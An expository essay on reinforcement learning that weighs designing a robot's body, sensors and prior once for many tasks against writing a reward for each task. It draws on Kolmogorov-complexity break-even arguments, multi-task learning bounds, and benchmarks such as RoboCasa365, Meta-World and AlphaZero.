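# Designing a body or prior once for many tasks, compared with designing a reward for each task

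## Body, sensors, prior and reward: what designers specify

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that the scores rise. Designers express what they want through the reward function, the rule that produces the scores. They can also shape much of the agent's behaviour through its body (its physical form and its actuators, the parts that move it), its sensors, and its prior, meaning whatever inclines it toward some behaviours before it learns a given task. For instance, a robot has less to learn about opening a drawer if its gripper fits the handle.

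Designers can often reduce the work on one of these components by doing more on another. They can put their effort into a body and a prior that serve many tasks, or into a separate reward for each task. Which option takes less work may depend on how many tasks there are.

A kitchen robot with a single arm might have to do 50 chores. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) provides a close counterpart in simulation. It is a benchmark of 365 kitchen tasks, with 50 chosen as targets, all for the same Franka Panda arm on a mobile base. Eighteen of the 50 take a single skill, such as closing the fridge or turning on the tap. The rest take several steps, up to 15 for packing two identical lunches. The robot's chores and how often each comes up form a task distribution. For example, the robot might turn on the tap twenty times a day and pack lunches once.

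### One environment, fifty reward functions

The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, define it by its parts. Write w for a state of the kitchen, robot included, and a for an action. The process then consists of:

- the set of possible states and the set of possible actions;
- the transition probabilities P(w′ | w, a), which give the chance that action a in state w leads to state w′;
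- a probability distribution over starting states;
- the reward function R(w, a), which gives a number for each action in each state;
- a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, and a horizon T, the number of steps in an attempt.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the kitchen came to be that way. A policy, which roboticists also call a controller, is the agent's rule for choosing actions: π(a | w) is the probability of action a in state w. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards:

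J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(wₜ, aₜ) ]

A Markov decision process without its reward function R is a controlled Markov process. *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018) uses a controlled Markov process, C, to describe an agent that will face many tasks in one environment. Adding a reward function r to C makes a complete decision process, and the same C can be combined with any number of different rewards. In the kitchen, C includes the arm, the counter and the way drawers slide, and r₁ to r₅₀ specify the chores. Beck and colleagues note that real tasks commonly share their states and actions but may differ in their dynamics and starting states as well as in their rewards.

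The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a robotics contest, roughly followed this division when it expanded. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes one of the entries, the 2026 edition kept the previous year's simulated robot and increased the number of household activities from 50 to 100. Each new activity required its own goal conditions and came with 200 demonstrations by people steering the robot remotely, for a total of 10,000 new demonstrations.

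### Where the body and the sensors enter

A Markov decision process has no separate symbol for the body. The body's influence is part of the transition probabilities P, because the effect of a motor command depends on the arm's length, strength and grip. Sensors do not appear, since the policy takes the state w directly as input. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2014) represents the body and sensors explicitly by splitting the loop between agent and world into three channels, each a rule that turns an input into a probability distribution over outputs.

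- The sensor channel β goes from the world state w to a sensor state s.
- The policy π goes from the sensor state s to an action a.
- The world channel α goes from w and a to the next world state w′.

The probability of one full turn of the loop is the product of the three:

β(s | w) · π(a | s) · α(w′ | w, a)

When the robot opens a drawer, β determines how the camera image depends on the handle's position, so moving the camera from the ceiling to the wrist changes β. The policy turns the image into a motor command. The world channel α, which has the same role as P, determines how that command affects the drawer, so longer fingers or a softer grip change α.

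Montúfar and colleagues count the body as part of the world, because the controller deals with both only through incoming and outgoing signals. Designers therefore choose some of α (the arm) and must accept the rest (gravity, a sticky drawer). Learning changes only the policy π, while β and α stay fixed. They define behaviour as the sequence of world states, whatever signals produced it. This allows trade-offs between body and policy, since a complex policy in a poorly shaped arm can produce the same behaviour as a simple policy in a well-shaped one. The reward function acts outside the loop, during training, by determining which π the agent ends up with.

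### Priors, built in and learned

Every learner needs a prior, usually called an inductive bias in machine learning, because no set of examples determines what to do in situations outside it. Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021), in *From Machine Learning to Robotics*, describe a spectrum from strong biases, which let a robot learn quickly from little data but limit it to a narrow set of tasks, to weak ones, which leave it flexible but require more data. They give the example of building in a preference for models of the world that agree with physics. A kitchen robot with this prior would not have to learn by trial and error that a mug keeps its shape when lifted. Roy, Posner and colleagues add that a body can itself encode inductive biases, so body and prior are not entirely separate.

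Priors can also come from earlier training. Nasiriany and colleagues first trained a model on demonstrations of 300 kitchen tasks and then tuned it on the 50 target chores. With 150 demonstrations per target chore, it succeeded in 42.2% of attempts. Without the first stage, the same model needed 500 demonstrations per chore to reach 43.7%, so the prior replaced roughly two thirds of the data for each chore. It helped almost as much on the 16 target chores that were missing from the first stage (30.8% against 33.3%). The model still needed tuning on the target chores, because without it the model almost never completed a chore of several steps.

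Later that year, a different prior did much better with less work per chore. StellarEdge AI's *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes a harness, which is software that connects a general-purpose model to a robot, measures the scene and checks each movement. Using the model GPT-6 Astra, the harness completed 73.2% of attempts at the same 50 chores, with five attempts per chore. It had no demonstrations or code for any particular chore. StellarEdge improved the harness over 13 rounds of development, using failures on many different tasks, then froze it before the evaluation.

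Meta-training can produce priors that make later learning fast. An outer loop runs through many tasks from the task distribution and adjusts how the agent learns, so that an inner loop needs only a few attempts to master a new task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result of the outer loop as a prior for tuning the agent to each task. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot chef that trains across many kitchens. This takes more data than training in a single kitchen, but it happens only once, and the robot can then adapt quickly to its owner's kitchen.

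### What it costs to specify one chore

One can measure how much designers must supply to get the behaviour they want in three ways: the length of the specification in bits, written in some fixed language; the hours of human work; or the amount of training data, counted as the demonstrations or attempts the agent needs. These measures can give conflicting results, even for a chore as simple as opening a drawer.

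ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.mobile_manipulation.open_cabinet_drawer* defines the task of opening a cabinet drawer in a robot simulator. Its success test, a few lines long, requires the drawer to be open past a threshold and nearly still. Using this test as the reward takes few bits and little effort to specify, but the robot needs a lot of data to learn from it because it gets no useful signal until it happens to open a drawer by chance.

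The file therefore also contains a "dense" reward, which gives credit for partial progress. At first the robot earns 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance from its gripper to the handle, so the score rises as the gripper approaches. Once the drawer begins to move, the robot instead earns a flat 2 points, plus up to 2 more as the drawer slides out. The total jumps to 5 at the threshold. This reward fits in about a dozen lines, so it still takes few bits to specify, but finding terms and weights that work takes human effort. ManiSkill does not require contributors to write dense rewards, citing the difficulty.

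Demonstrations need no reward function, but people must collect them for each task. Nasiriany and colleagues collected 500 for each target chore, including opening a drawer. The recordings total 208 hours, or about four hours per chore. For 60 of the single-skill tasks, a program expanded 100 human demonstrations into 10,000 synthetic ones with little extra human work. Pretraining on the human demonstrations alone led to slightly better results on the target chores than pretraining that included the synthetic ones (52.5% against 51.1%).

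An engineer can also program the behaviour by hand, without rewards or demonstrations. *CaP-X* (2026), a study of coding agents for robots, reports that this takes a few hours for lifting or stacking a cube, and that the effort varies sharply with the complexity of the task.

A count of bits also depends on what the rest of the system already provides. The drawer test is short because the simulator supplies the drawer's exact position. In a physical kitchen, someone would first have to add a sensor or a vision system to measure it, so a reward that is short to write may still require expensive sensors.

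Short specifications can also contain mistakes. The written description of the drawer chore requires the drawer to be at least 90% open, but the code sets the threshold at 75%. The dense reward also gives its full 5 points when the drawer is past the threshold but still sliding fast, although the success test requires it to be nearly still. Such differences between what designers specified and what they wanted are misspecifications.

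### Tasks and rewards are not the same thing

Researchers often define a task by its reward function. Under that definition, 50 tasks need 50 rewards however much work each reward takes to design, so we can't infer the amount of work from the count. Designers could also reduce the count to one, without reducing the work, by writing a single function R(w, a, k) that takes the task number k as an extra input.

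In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to do something. They separate the question of what the task is from the question of which signal can convey it to Bob, and suggest that reward answers the second. If a task is a goal that someone sets for an agent in an environment, and reward is one way to express it, then we can ask how much new reward design each task requires, and the answer can vary from case to case.

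Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a simple example, "always go in the same direction". Suppose the robot may wipe the counter leftward or rightward, so long as it never switches. A reward that makes both policies optimal must make both strokes optimal at every spot on the counter, so a robot that switches back and forth does equally well. Designers could solve this by including the previous stroke in the state, but they would then have to change what the agent senses or remembers before they specify the reward.

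Even when a reward can express the task, it may also have to help the agent learn it. Abel and colleagues call rewards that serve this second purpose "bread crumbs", as distinct from the reward that defines the task. In the drawer chore, the success test defines the task and the dense reward provides the bread crumbs. Complaints about the effort of designing rewards are mostly about the bread crumbs. For example, when *Scalable Multi-Task Data Generation via Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes reward engineering "for every single task" as tedious and slow, it is referring to manual tuning.

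### One task and many

Suppose the robot will only open one drawer. Its designers could use a very crude reward if they gave the arm a hook that fits the handle and a controller that tends to pull from the start. But they would have to know where the handle is and which way the drawer slides, and build that knowledge into the arm and controller. This illustrates the conservation claim about single tasks, which is that designers who do less work on the reward must do more on the body or the prior.

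The comparison may change with 50 chores, because designers develop the arm and a prior about how objects move only once, then add only what is specific to each chore. Spreading this one-time work over all the tasks that benefit from it is called amortization. The many-task claim is that amortization can reduce the total design work even if no single chore would have justified the shared design.

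There are three objections to this claim. The first is that the design effort only moves to the tasks on which the agent trains. Gupta and colleagues write that meta-reinforcement learning "shifts the human burden from algorithm to task design". The second is that rewards can also be reused, which would leave body and prior with no special advantage. *RARM* (2026), for example, replaces task-specific reward engineering with a general-purpose visual comparator that needs one reference demonstration. The third is that a shared design spreads its flaws. This happens on a small scale in ManiSkill, where the cabinet-door task inherits the drawer task's dense reward, which gives the full 5 points even for a part that is still moving.

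## The case for reuse: one design cost shared by many tasks

The conservation claim about single tasks and the many-task claim can both be true. The inequality that rules out an overall saving from the body and prior on one task still allows a large saving across fifty, so a defender of shared designs can concede the single-task claim.

### One chore: why the total does not fall

Designers can use Kolmogorov complexity to measure, in bits, how much they must specify. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest such program when it can also read y. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that switching to another programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x.

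Let B be a policy for opening the drawer, written out as a file, and let m = K(B), so that nobody can compress B below m bits. Let D be an L-bit description of a body and prior, such as the drawings for a hooked arm and the code for a controller that tends to pull. Two programs together produce B:

1. The first takes about L bits and prints D.
2. The second takes K(B | D) bits, reads D and prints B.

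Joining them takes a further constant number of bits, c. The result is a complete program for B, and no such program is shorter than m bits, so

m ≤ L + K(B | D) + c

m − K(B | D) ≤ L + c

The left side of the second line is the number of bits the body and prior save on this chore. They can save at most about L bits, the number needed to specify them. The constant c depends on the programming language but not on the chore. It could matter for very short behaviours, but the examples below omit it.

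A robot can open a drawer in many acceptable ways, and designers need only specify one of them. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) allows for this by defining a task's complexity at a chosen level of performance. In its version of the same inequality, a trained model replaces the arm, and a task's complexity is at most its complexity given the model plus the amount of information needed to encode the model.

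Statisticians call this kind of description a two-part code: one part for a model and one for the data given that model. The first part is easy to leave out. *Learning Options via Compression* (2022), which uses the idea to find reusable skills for agents, writes the total as model length plus message length but directly minimizes only the message length. If designers reported only the second part for the kitchen robot, the drawer chore would seem to need almost no description with the hooked arm.

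Conservation means that a design needs at least as many bits as it saves on any one chore, and it can easily need more. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines the information that two strings share as I(x; y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), which equals K(x) − K(x | y) apart from a small logarithmic term. The saving on a chore is therefore the number of bits that the design and the behaviour share. The hook shares many bits with the pulling motion. A wrist joint that stays still while the drawer opens adds to L and saves nothing on this chore.

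Nobody can calculate m exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Any working program gives an upper limit on m. Lower limits are much harder to establish. Finzi and colleagues cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem that no formal system can prove that a specific string's complexity exceeds a certain threshold, often no more than a few thousand bits. Conservation therefore constrains any honest account of the design costs, but the figures have to come from somewhere else.

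### Fifty chores: the break-even number

With N chores and no shared design, designers pay for each chore in full. If the average chore takes m bits, the total is

N × m

With a shared design they pay L once, then whatever remains to be specified for each chore. Writing rᵢ for the remainder on chore i, the total is

L + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N

Let s be the average saving per chore, which is m minus the average remainder. The shared design is cheaper when N × s is greater than L, or in other words when

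N > L / s

A design breaks even after L/s chores. Conservation limits s, the saving on any one chore, to about L, so L/s cannot be much below 1, and a design can at best break even on the first chore. It can then save the same amount on every later chore without being designed again.

N is the number of different chores, regardless of how often each is done. A robot that turns on the tap twenty times a day needs only one specification of that chore.

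Suppose each chore takes 1,020 bits on its own and the shared body and prior take 1,000. The table gives the total number of bits for several values of s.

| Average saving s | Left to specify per chore | Total for 1 chore | Total for 3 chores | Total for 50 chores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared design | 1,020 | 1,020 | 3,060 | 51,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 | 1,060 | 2,000 |
| 400 | 620 | 1,620 | 2,860 | 32,000 |
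| 20 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 51,000 |
| 0 | 1,020 | 2,020 | 4,060 | 52,000 |
| −100 | 1,120 | 2,120 | 4,360 | 57,000 |

If s is 1,000, the design contains nearly everything the chores require, and designers add only 20 bits for each, enough to pick one goal out of about a million. One chore takes 1,020 bits with or without the shared design, but fifty take 2,000 bits with it and 51,000 without. If s is 400, the design breaks even at 2.5 chores, so it takes more bits than it saves for two chores and saves more than it takes for three. If s is 20, the design breaks even only at the fiftieth chore, and if s is zero or negative, it never does.

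A negative saving is almost impossible in the idealized measure, because a program that can read D can also ignore it. The saving can be negative for a real robot, because its arm is present in every task. If the hook gets in the way when the robot wipes the counter, designers have to specify a way around it. A learned prior can also require extra training data if the robot must first unlearn a habit.

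The size of s depends on how much the chores have in common. The two-program argument extends to N chores: the shared design and the remainders together cannot take fewer bits than the shortest joint description of all N behaviours, apart from a constant for each chore. Designers who specify the chores separately describe the common part N times, and a shared design can save only this repetition. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) analyses an extreme case where the solution to each task comes from a "universal prior", a distribution that favours short programs and has no other structure. The probability that past data share more than k bits with the next solution then shrinks in proportion to 2⁻ᵏ, so experience is almost useless. Kitchens have much more structure, since the same mechanics apply to every drawer.

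The formula also works in hours or demonstrations, but the break-even number may change. In *RoboCasa365*, the recorded demonstrations came to about four hours per chore. If a team spent 2,000 hours on a prior that made those recordings unnecessary, it would need 500 chores to recover the time. The same prior might break even much sooner in bits. The shared L bits could also describe a reusable reward model instead of a body or a prior, so the objection that rewards can be reused is serious.

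### Measured savings

Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert (2025), in *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning*, measured both parts of the cost for neural networks that classify images, text and tables. They counted how many numbers training had to set for a network to reach 90% of its usual accuracy. When they trained the networks jointly, the tasks shared k basis vectors, each described by l numbers, and each task added k numbers of its own to say how to combine them. With n tasks, the cost per task was

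lk/n + k

The first term is the shared cost divided among the tasks, and the second is what remains for each task.

For 30 tasks on handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, separate training needed 400 numbers per task. Joint training needed 650 shared numbers and 10 per task, or about 32 per task in all. Before counting the shared numbers, joint training saved 390 per task, so it would break even at 650/390, or about 1.7 tasks. Another 30 digit tasks, with permuted labels, had much less in common. They needed 3,500 shared numbers and 50 per task, compared with 300 per task for separate training, which puts break-even at 14 tasks. Both break-even points assume that a smaller set of tasks would have used the same basis, although Zakerinia and colleagues chose its size for the full set. They also calculate that if the tasks were completely unrelated, each would need its own basis vector, and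 joint training would need slightly more numbers than separate training.

Once a large prior exists, there may be very little left to learn for a new task. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a pretrained language model's answers to school-level maths problems. The model had 7.6 billion parameters, but they changed it through only 13 trained parameters, which take up 26 bytes. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. Larger models needed smaller changes to get close to their best performance.

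Besides those 208 bits, the designers supplied 7,500 problems with answers. Their reward marked each attempt right or wrong, which gives at most one bit, and training made four attempts at each problem in each of three passes, so the reward signal could have carried up to 90,000 bits. The gain may also be smaller than it looks. In another of their experiments, with different training problems, the same model scored 88.2% before training, and training 13 parameters raised that to only 91.8%. Morris and colleagues add that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, in which case the prior already contained part of the task.

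There is similar evidence for agents that learn from rewards. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes an agent that learns a policy for each task while staying close to a simpler default policy. After training on related tasks in navigation or gait control, it learned a new task from the same domain faster than an agent with the same architecture but no default policy. The default policy acts as the shared prior, so for each task the agent only has to learn how to depart from it.

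### How many examples each task needs

Learning theory has a counterpart to the many-task formula that counts training examples instead of bits. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, considers a learner that trains on n tasks at once and looks for a set of features that suits all of them. In the kitchen, one such feature might be the distance from the gripper to the nearest handle. The number of examples the learner needs for each task is of the order

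a + b/n

Here a is on the order of the number of examples one task would need if the learner already had the right features, and b measures the complexity of the feature sets it has to choose from. A learner that learned each task separately would need a + b examples per task. As n grows, b/n shrinks towards zero, so the number of examples needed per task approaches a.

If we ignore the constants that "of the order" hides, setting a = 20 and b = 1,000 reproduces the first case in the table. A single task takes 1,020 examples, while fifty tasks take 40 each, or 2,000 in total. *Learning Model Bias* (Baxter, 2019), an earlier paper dating from the mid-1990s, shows that sharing can reduce the number of examples per task by as much as a factor of n, or not at all. The reduction is a factor of nearly n when the shared part of the network is much larger than the part for each task, but sharing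 hardly helps when most of the network is specific to each task.

In a small experiment from the same paper, a neural network had to learn functions of ten binary inputs. Each function depended only on how many of the inputs were 1. When trained on 131 examples of one function, the network learned it perfectly, but its internal features did not reflect this shared structure. When it was trained on 13 functions with only 31 examples of each, its features captured the structure perfectly. The number of examples per function fell by about three quarters, although the total rose from 131 to 403.

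Baxter's bound assumes that all the tasks are drawn independently from one environment, meaning a fixed probability distribution over tasks. It doesn't guarantee that features learned from kitchen chores will work for gardening. Even within one environment, the learner must train on enough tasks before it can rely on the features for new ones, and in Baxter's analysis the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to b. A rich set of possible features could therefore require a great many training tasks. Baxter calls the bound "very large" but expects learners to do better in practice, because the bound covers the worst case.

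The theory is also about learning from labelled examples, so it applies most directly to a robot that learns from demonstrations. It does not measure the hours an engineer spends tuning a dense reward.

### What more tasks cannot reduce

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") distinguishes between uncertainty that more tasks can remove and uncertainty that only more data on each task can remove. The learner starts with a prior p, a probability distribution over possible solutions, and ends with another distribution q after seeing the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ p) measures how far q is from p. It is roughly the amount of information needed to specify the learned solution to someone who already has the prior, and a good prior makes it small.

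Amit and Meir (2018), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, apply this to a learner that acquires the prior itself from n training tasks. It begins with H₀, a distribution over possible priors, and ends with H. For task i, write tᵢ for the number of training examples and qᵢ for the learned distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error on a new task is at most the sum of three terms:

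- the average error on the training data;
- the task term, (1/n) Σᵢ √( [KL(H ‖ H₀) + E KL(qᵢ ‖ p) + log(2n tᵢ/δ)] / [2(tᵢ − 1)] );
- the environment term, √( [KL(H ‖ H₀) + log(2n/δ)] / [2(n − 1)] ).

E is the average over priors p drawn from H. Errors range from 0 to 1. As in Baxter's work, the training tasks and the new task must come from the same distribution.

The environment term reflects the risk that the training tasks were a misleading sample, and it vanishes as the number of training tasks, n, grows. The task term is an average over tasks, so adding more tasks does not make it vanish, and log(2n tᵢ/δ) makes it grow slightly. It vanishes only as the number of examples per task increases, though a better prior can reduce it by making KL(qᵢ ‖ p) smaller. A robot that has trained on a thousand chores may therefore still need data on the next one, even if its prior is excellent.

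The environment term shrinks slowly as the number of training tasks grows. With δ = 0.05 and 50 tasks, it alone allows at least 28 percentage points of error, even if KL(H ‖ H₀) is zero. With 5,000 tasks, it could fall to about 3.5 points. At the scale of one kitchen, the bound is more useful for distinguishing the two sources of uncertainty than for predicting how well the robot will do.

The task term includes the cost of the shared prior, KL(H ‖ H₀), in full for every task, so this version of the bound does not fully reflect amortization. Zakerinia and Lampert (2025), in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*, discuss a bound on the average error over the training tasks in which the complexity is

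KL(H ‖ H₀) + Σᵢ E KL(qᵢ ‖ p)

The shared cost appears once in the bound and each task adds its own remainder, as in L + r₁ + … + r_N. The bound divides this sum by a quantity that grows with the number of tasks. Zakerinia and Lampert also prove bounds for tasks with different amounts of data, under which a task with few examples does not weaken the guarantee for a task with many. A kitchen robot would probably need this, since some chores are much easier to demonstrate than others.

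With compact encodings, such guarantees can be strong enough to be useful. For the digits with shuffled pixels, Zakerinia and colleagues could guarantee an error of at most 61.2% when they trained the networks separately and 19.6% when they trained them jointly. For a new task of the same kind, the guaranteed limit fell from 60.4% to 15.1%. It fell much less on one set of photograph tasks, from 99.4% to 83.0%.

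### Chess: a short reward and complex play

Chess seems to contradict the idea that complex behaviour takes many bits to specify. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained AlphaZero with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. Training with a reward that takes only a few bits to specify produced a network that takes megabytes to store. If designers can get such complex play from so short a reward, they may have little to gain from sharing a body or prior across tasks.

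But Silver and colleagues supplied more than the reward. They gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to simulate future positions, recognize the end of a game and score the result. They matched its inputs and outputs to the shape of the board and encoded 4,672 possible moves in advance. They also supplied the learning algorithm, a search procedure and a limit on the length of a game. AlphaZero then played 44 million games against itself.

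The length of the reward therefore does not measure the complexity of the behaviour. A full account has to list everything else the designers supplied or assumed. The reward still matters a great deal, because reversing its sign would take almost no extra bits and train a program to lose.

In Kolmogorov's sense, the self-play games added almost no information to AlphaZero's network. Anyone with the rules, the reward, the learning program and its random seed could reproduce every game and the final network, though this would take a lot of computation. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most the length of that short package plus a constant, and conservation holds because m is small.

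Finzi and colleagues argue that this shows a weakness in the measure, which ignores how much computation a program needs. They propose counting only programs that run within a time limit. Among these, they take the one that gives the shortest two-part description of the data, and call that program's length the "epiplexity" of the data. Measured this way, computation can create structure that a learner with limited time could not otherwise obtain.

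This means that L for a shared prior depends on what is left out of the count. A pretrained network may take up gigabytes of storage even if a much shorter program could recreate it with a lot of computation. Designers can count either the stored network or the program that produces it, but they have to use the same rule for the separate designs, and they should report the computation alongside the bits. Otherwise the choice of rule could make the prior's L look large or close to zero.

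Experience is also much easier to generate in chess than in a kitchen, because a computer can simulate chess exactly from its rules. To give a robot comparable practice, someone has to build an accurate simulator or let the robot pull on real drawers, where 44 million attempts at one minute each would take about 84 years.

AlphaZero is an example of a shared design. Silver and colleagues used the same network architecture and nearly all the same settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, whereas the strongest chess programs of the time relied on features and search rules that experts had tuned for chess. They reused the design work but trained a separate network from random weights for each game, which took another 24 million games of shogi and 21 million of Go.

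## The case that the cost moves into the training tasks

AlphaZero's short reward was only a small part of what its designers supplied. Similarly, a learned prior may leave very little to specify for a new chore, but the agent acquired that prior by training on other chores, and somebody had to design those chores and their rewards. If L, the cost of the shared design, leaves out that work, the saving looks larger than it is.

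Gupta and colleagues write that meta-reinforcement learning shifts the human burden to task design. They call specifying training tasks tedious, and note that a meta-trained agent adapts best to new tasks from the distribution it trained on. Designers therefore can't just train it on whatever tasks are easiest to write. Beck and colleagues also say that human effort is still needed, much of it to develop the training environments.

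### Where meta-training needs rewards

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a widely used algorithm, shows where the rewards enter. It looks for starting parameters θ from which a policy can learn any of the training tasks quickly. Let Jᵢ(θ) be the expected total reward on training task i for a policy with parameters θ. The inner loop takes a small step of size η toward a better policy for that task:

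θᵢ = θ + η ∇Jᵢ(θ)

The outer loop then changes the starting point so that the adapted policies do better, summing over the training tasks with a step size η′:

θ ← θ + η′ ∇ Σᵢ Jᵢ(θᵢ)

The agent cannot calculate Jᵢ without the reward function for task i, so it needs rewards in three places:

- in the inner loop, to learn each training task;
- in the outer loop, to measure how well that learning went;
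- after meta-training, to learn each new task.

The same reward function can serve both loops, so M training tasks need M reward functions, not 2M. Designers can also use different rewards in the two loops. Beck and colleagues describe a company that fits a few laboratory kitchens with expensive sensors to detect scratched counters and water damage. The outer loop uses these sensors to score the robot chef and trains an inner loop that doesn't need them, so customers don't have to install any. The company still pays for the sensors in its laboratory. The method also assumes the robot can work out, without seeing any rewards, how a new kitchen differs from the others.

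The number of reward functions needed depends on how broad the prior has to be. A single formula with an adjustable target, such as "run at speed v", defines an unlimited number of tasks. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-World*, point out that most earlier research used variations like this, such as different running directions for a simulated robot. They argue that an agent trained so narrowly is very unlikely to learn quickly to open a door if it has never encountered one. Designers can write rewards for narrow variations with little effort, but a prior for fifty different chores may need dozens of separate reward functions.

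### Meta-World: fifty rewards, written twice

Meta-World is a benchmark of 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, including opening a drawer, closing a door and pushing a coffee mug. In its hardest test of meta-learning, the agent trains on 45 tasks and then has to learn the other five, and each of the 50 needs a reward.

Yu and colleagues made these rewards dense so that an ordinary learning algorithm could solve each task on its own. They also gave the rewards a shared structure, because differences in scale can make related tasks look unrelated to the learner and lead it to favor the tasks with the largest rewards. They built the rewards from the same few components, for reaching, grasping and placing, and kept every reward between 0 and 10.

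That description fits the benchmark's second set of rewards, V2. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how the rewards changed. For the first set, V1, the designers wrote a single reward that led the arm through six steps, from positioning the open gripper above an object to lowering the object at its goal. They adapted it to the other tasks by removing steps. For some tasks, a policy could maximize the resulting reward and still rarely succeed. V2 later replaced V1 without any clear record of the change.

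V2 consists of 50 mostly unique reward functions. Its designers wanted PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to learn each task within 20 million steps. They also wanted the rewards to have similar scales and not dictate particular movements, and they found it hard to meet all these goals at once. They built each reward from conditions, such as whether the gripper holds the object, and could add more until PPO learned the task well enough. PPO eventually reached about 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks.

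Researchers kept comparing results from the two sets as if the sets were the same. McLean and colleagues retested three algorithms that train one policy on many tasks and differ in how they divide the network into shared and task-specific parts. The table gives success rates in percent. The published figures come from the paper that introduced MOORE. That paper compared soft modularization trained on V1 with MOORE trained on V2.

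| Tasks and rewards | Soft modularization | PaCo | MOORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, published | 71.8 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| 10 tasks, retested on V1 | 71.4 | 26.2 | 61.4 |
| 10 tasks, retested on V2 | 84.9 | 73.6 | 83.2 |
| 50 tasks, published | 61.0 | 57.3 | 72.9 |
| 50 tasks, retested on V1 | 60.6 | 18.6 | 61.2 |
| 50 tasks, retested on V2 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 65.3 |

On ten tasks, MOORE's published lead over soft modularization was 16.9 points. When both train on the same rewards, soft modularization leads by 10 points on V1 and 1.7 on V2. On 50 tasks, MOORE's published lead was 11.9 points, but on the same rewards the gap is less than one point in either direction, although a second table in the same paper lists MOORE at 72.0% on V2 instead of 65.3%. PaCo's success rate on ten tasks nearly triples when the rewards change.

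These three algorithms learn a fixed set of tasks, but the rewards can matter for meta-learning too. McLean and colleagues found that MAML did about equally well on both sets of rewards, while RL², an algorithm whose policy receives past rewards as an input, did much worse on V1. They suggest that the large, uneven rewards in V1 made RL² harder to train.

Some of the apparent benefit of a shared policy or prior comes from careful reward design. Designing rewards for a set of M training tasks also takes more work than designing M rewards separately, because designers have to adjust the rewards to one another. But many research groups have since used the same 50 rewards, so the design work is now spread across them and each group's share is small.

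Designers may also be able to avoid writing the dense part of each reward. Zou, Ren and colleagues, in *Learning Task-Distribution Reward Shaping with Meta-Learning*, observe that someone with many tasks must either write a separate set of hints for each task or find general hints, which is presumably harder. They train a network to supply the hints. It learns a function Φ that estimates how promising each state is, and adds this term to the task's own reward:

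γΦ(w′) − Φ(w)

Here γ is the discount factor and w′ is the state that follows w. Adding a term of this form never changes which policies are best. If Φ equals the highest total reward the agent can expect from each state, the best action earns zero on average and no action earns more, so the agent no longer has to look ahead. On simulated mazes, the learned hints worked better than hints written by hand. Each training task still needed a reward that defined its goal.

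### Work outside the reward

People adjust more than the reward to make training succeed. They also choose what the agent observes, what its actions control, where each attempt starts, which goals it practises and when an attempt ends early. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, call all of this environment shaping, and argue that doing it by hand is the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning on many different robot tasks. In the popular set of simulated environments they studied, engineers had tailored the environments and left the learning algorithms at their default settings.

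They tested how much the tailoring matters by undoing one choice at a time, then retraining the robot and scoring it in an environment without any shaping. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Choice undone | Robot hand | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Dense reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Choice of actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Choice of observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
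| Early ending of attempts | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Varied starting states | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Varied goals | 141,155 | not tested | −2,516 |

The humanoid kept more than two thirds of its score without the dense reward, but almost none of it without the engineers' choice of actions or observations. Shaping doesn't always help, though. The robot hand scored far higher when it practised a single goal.

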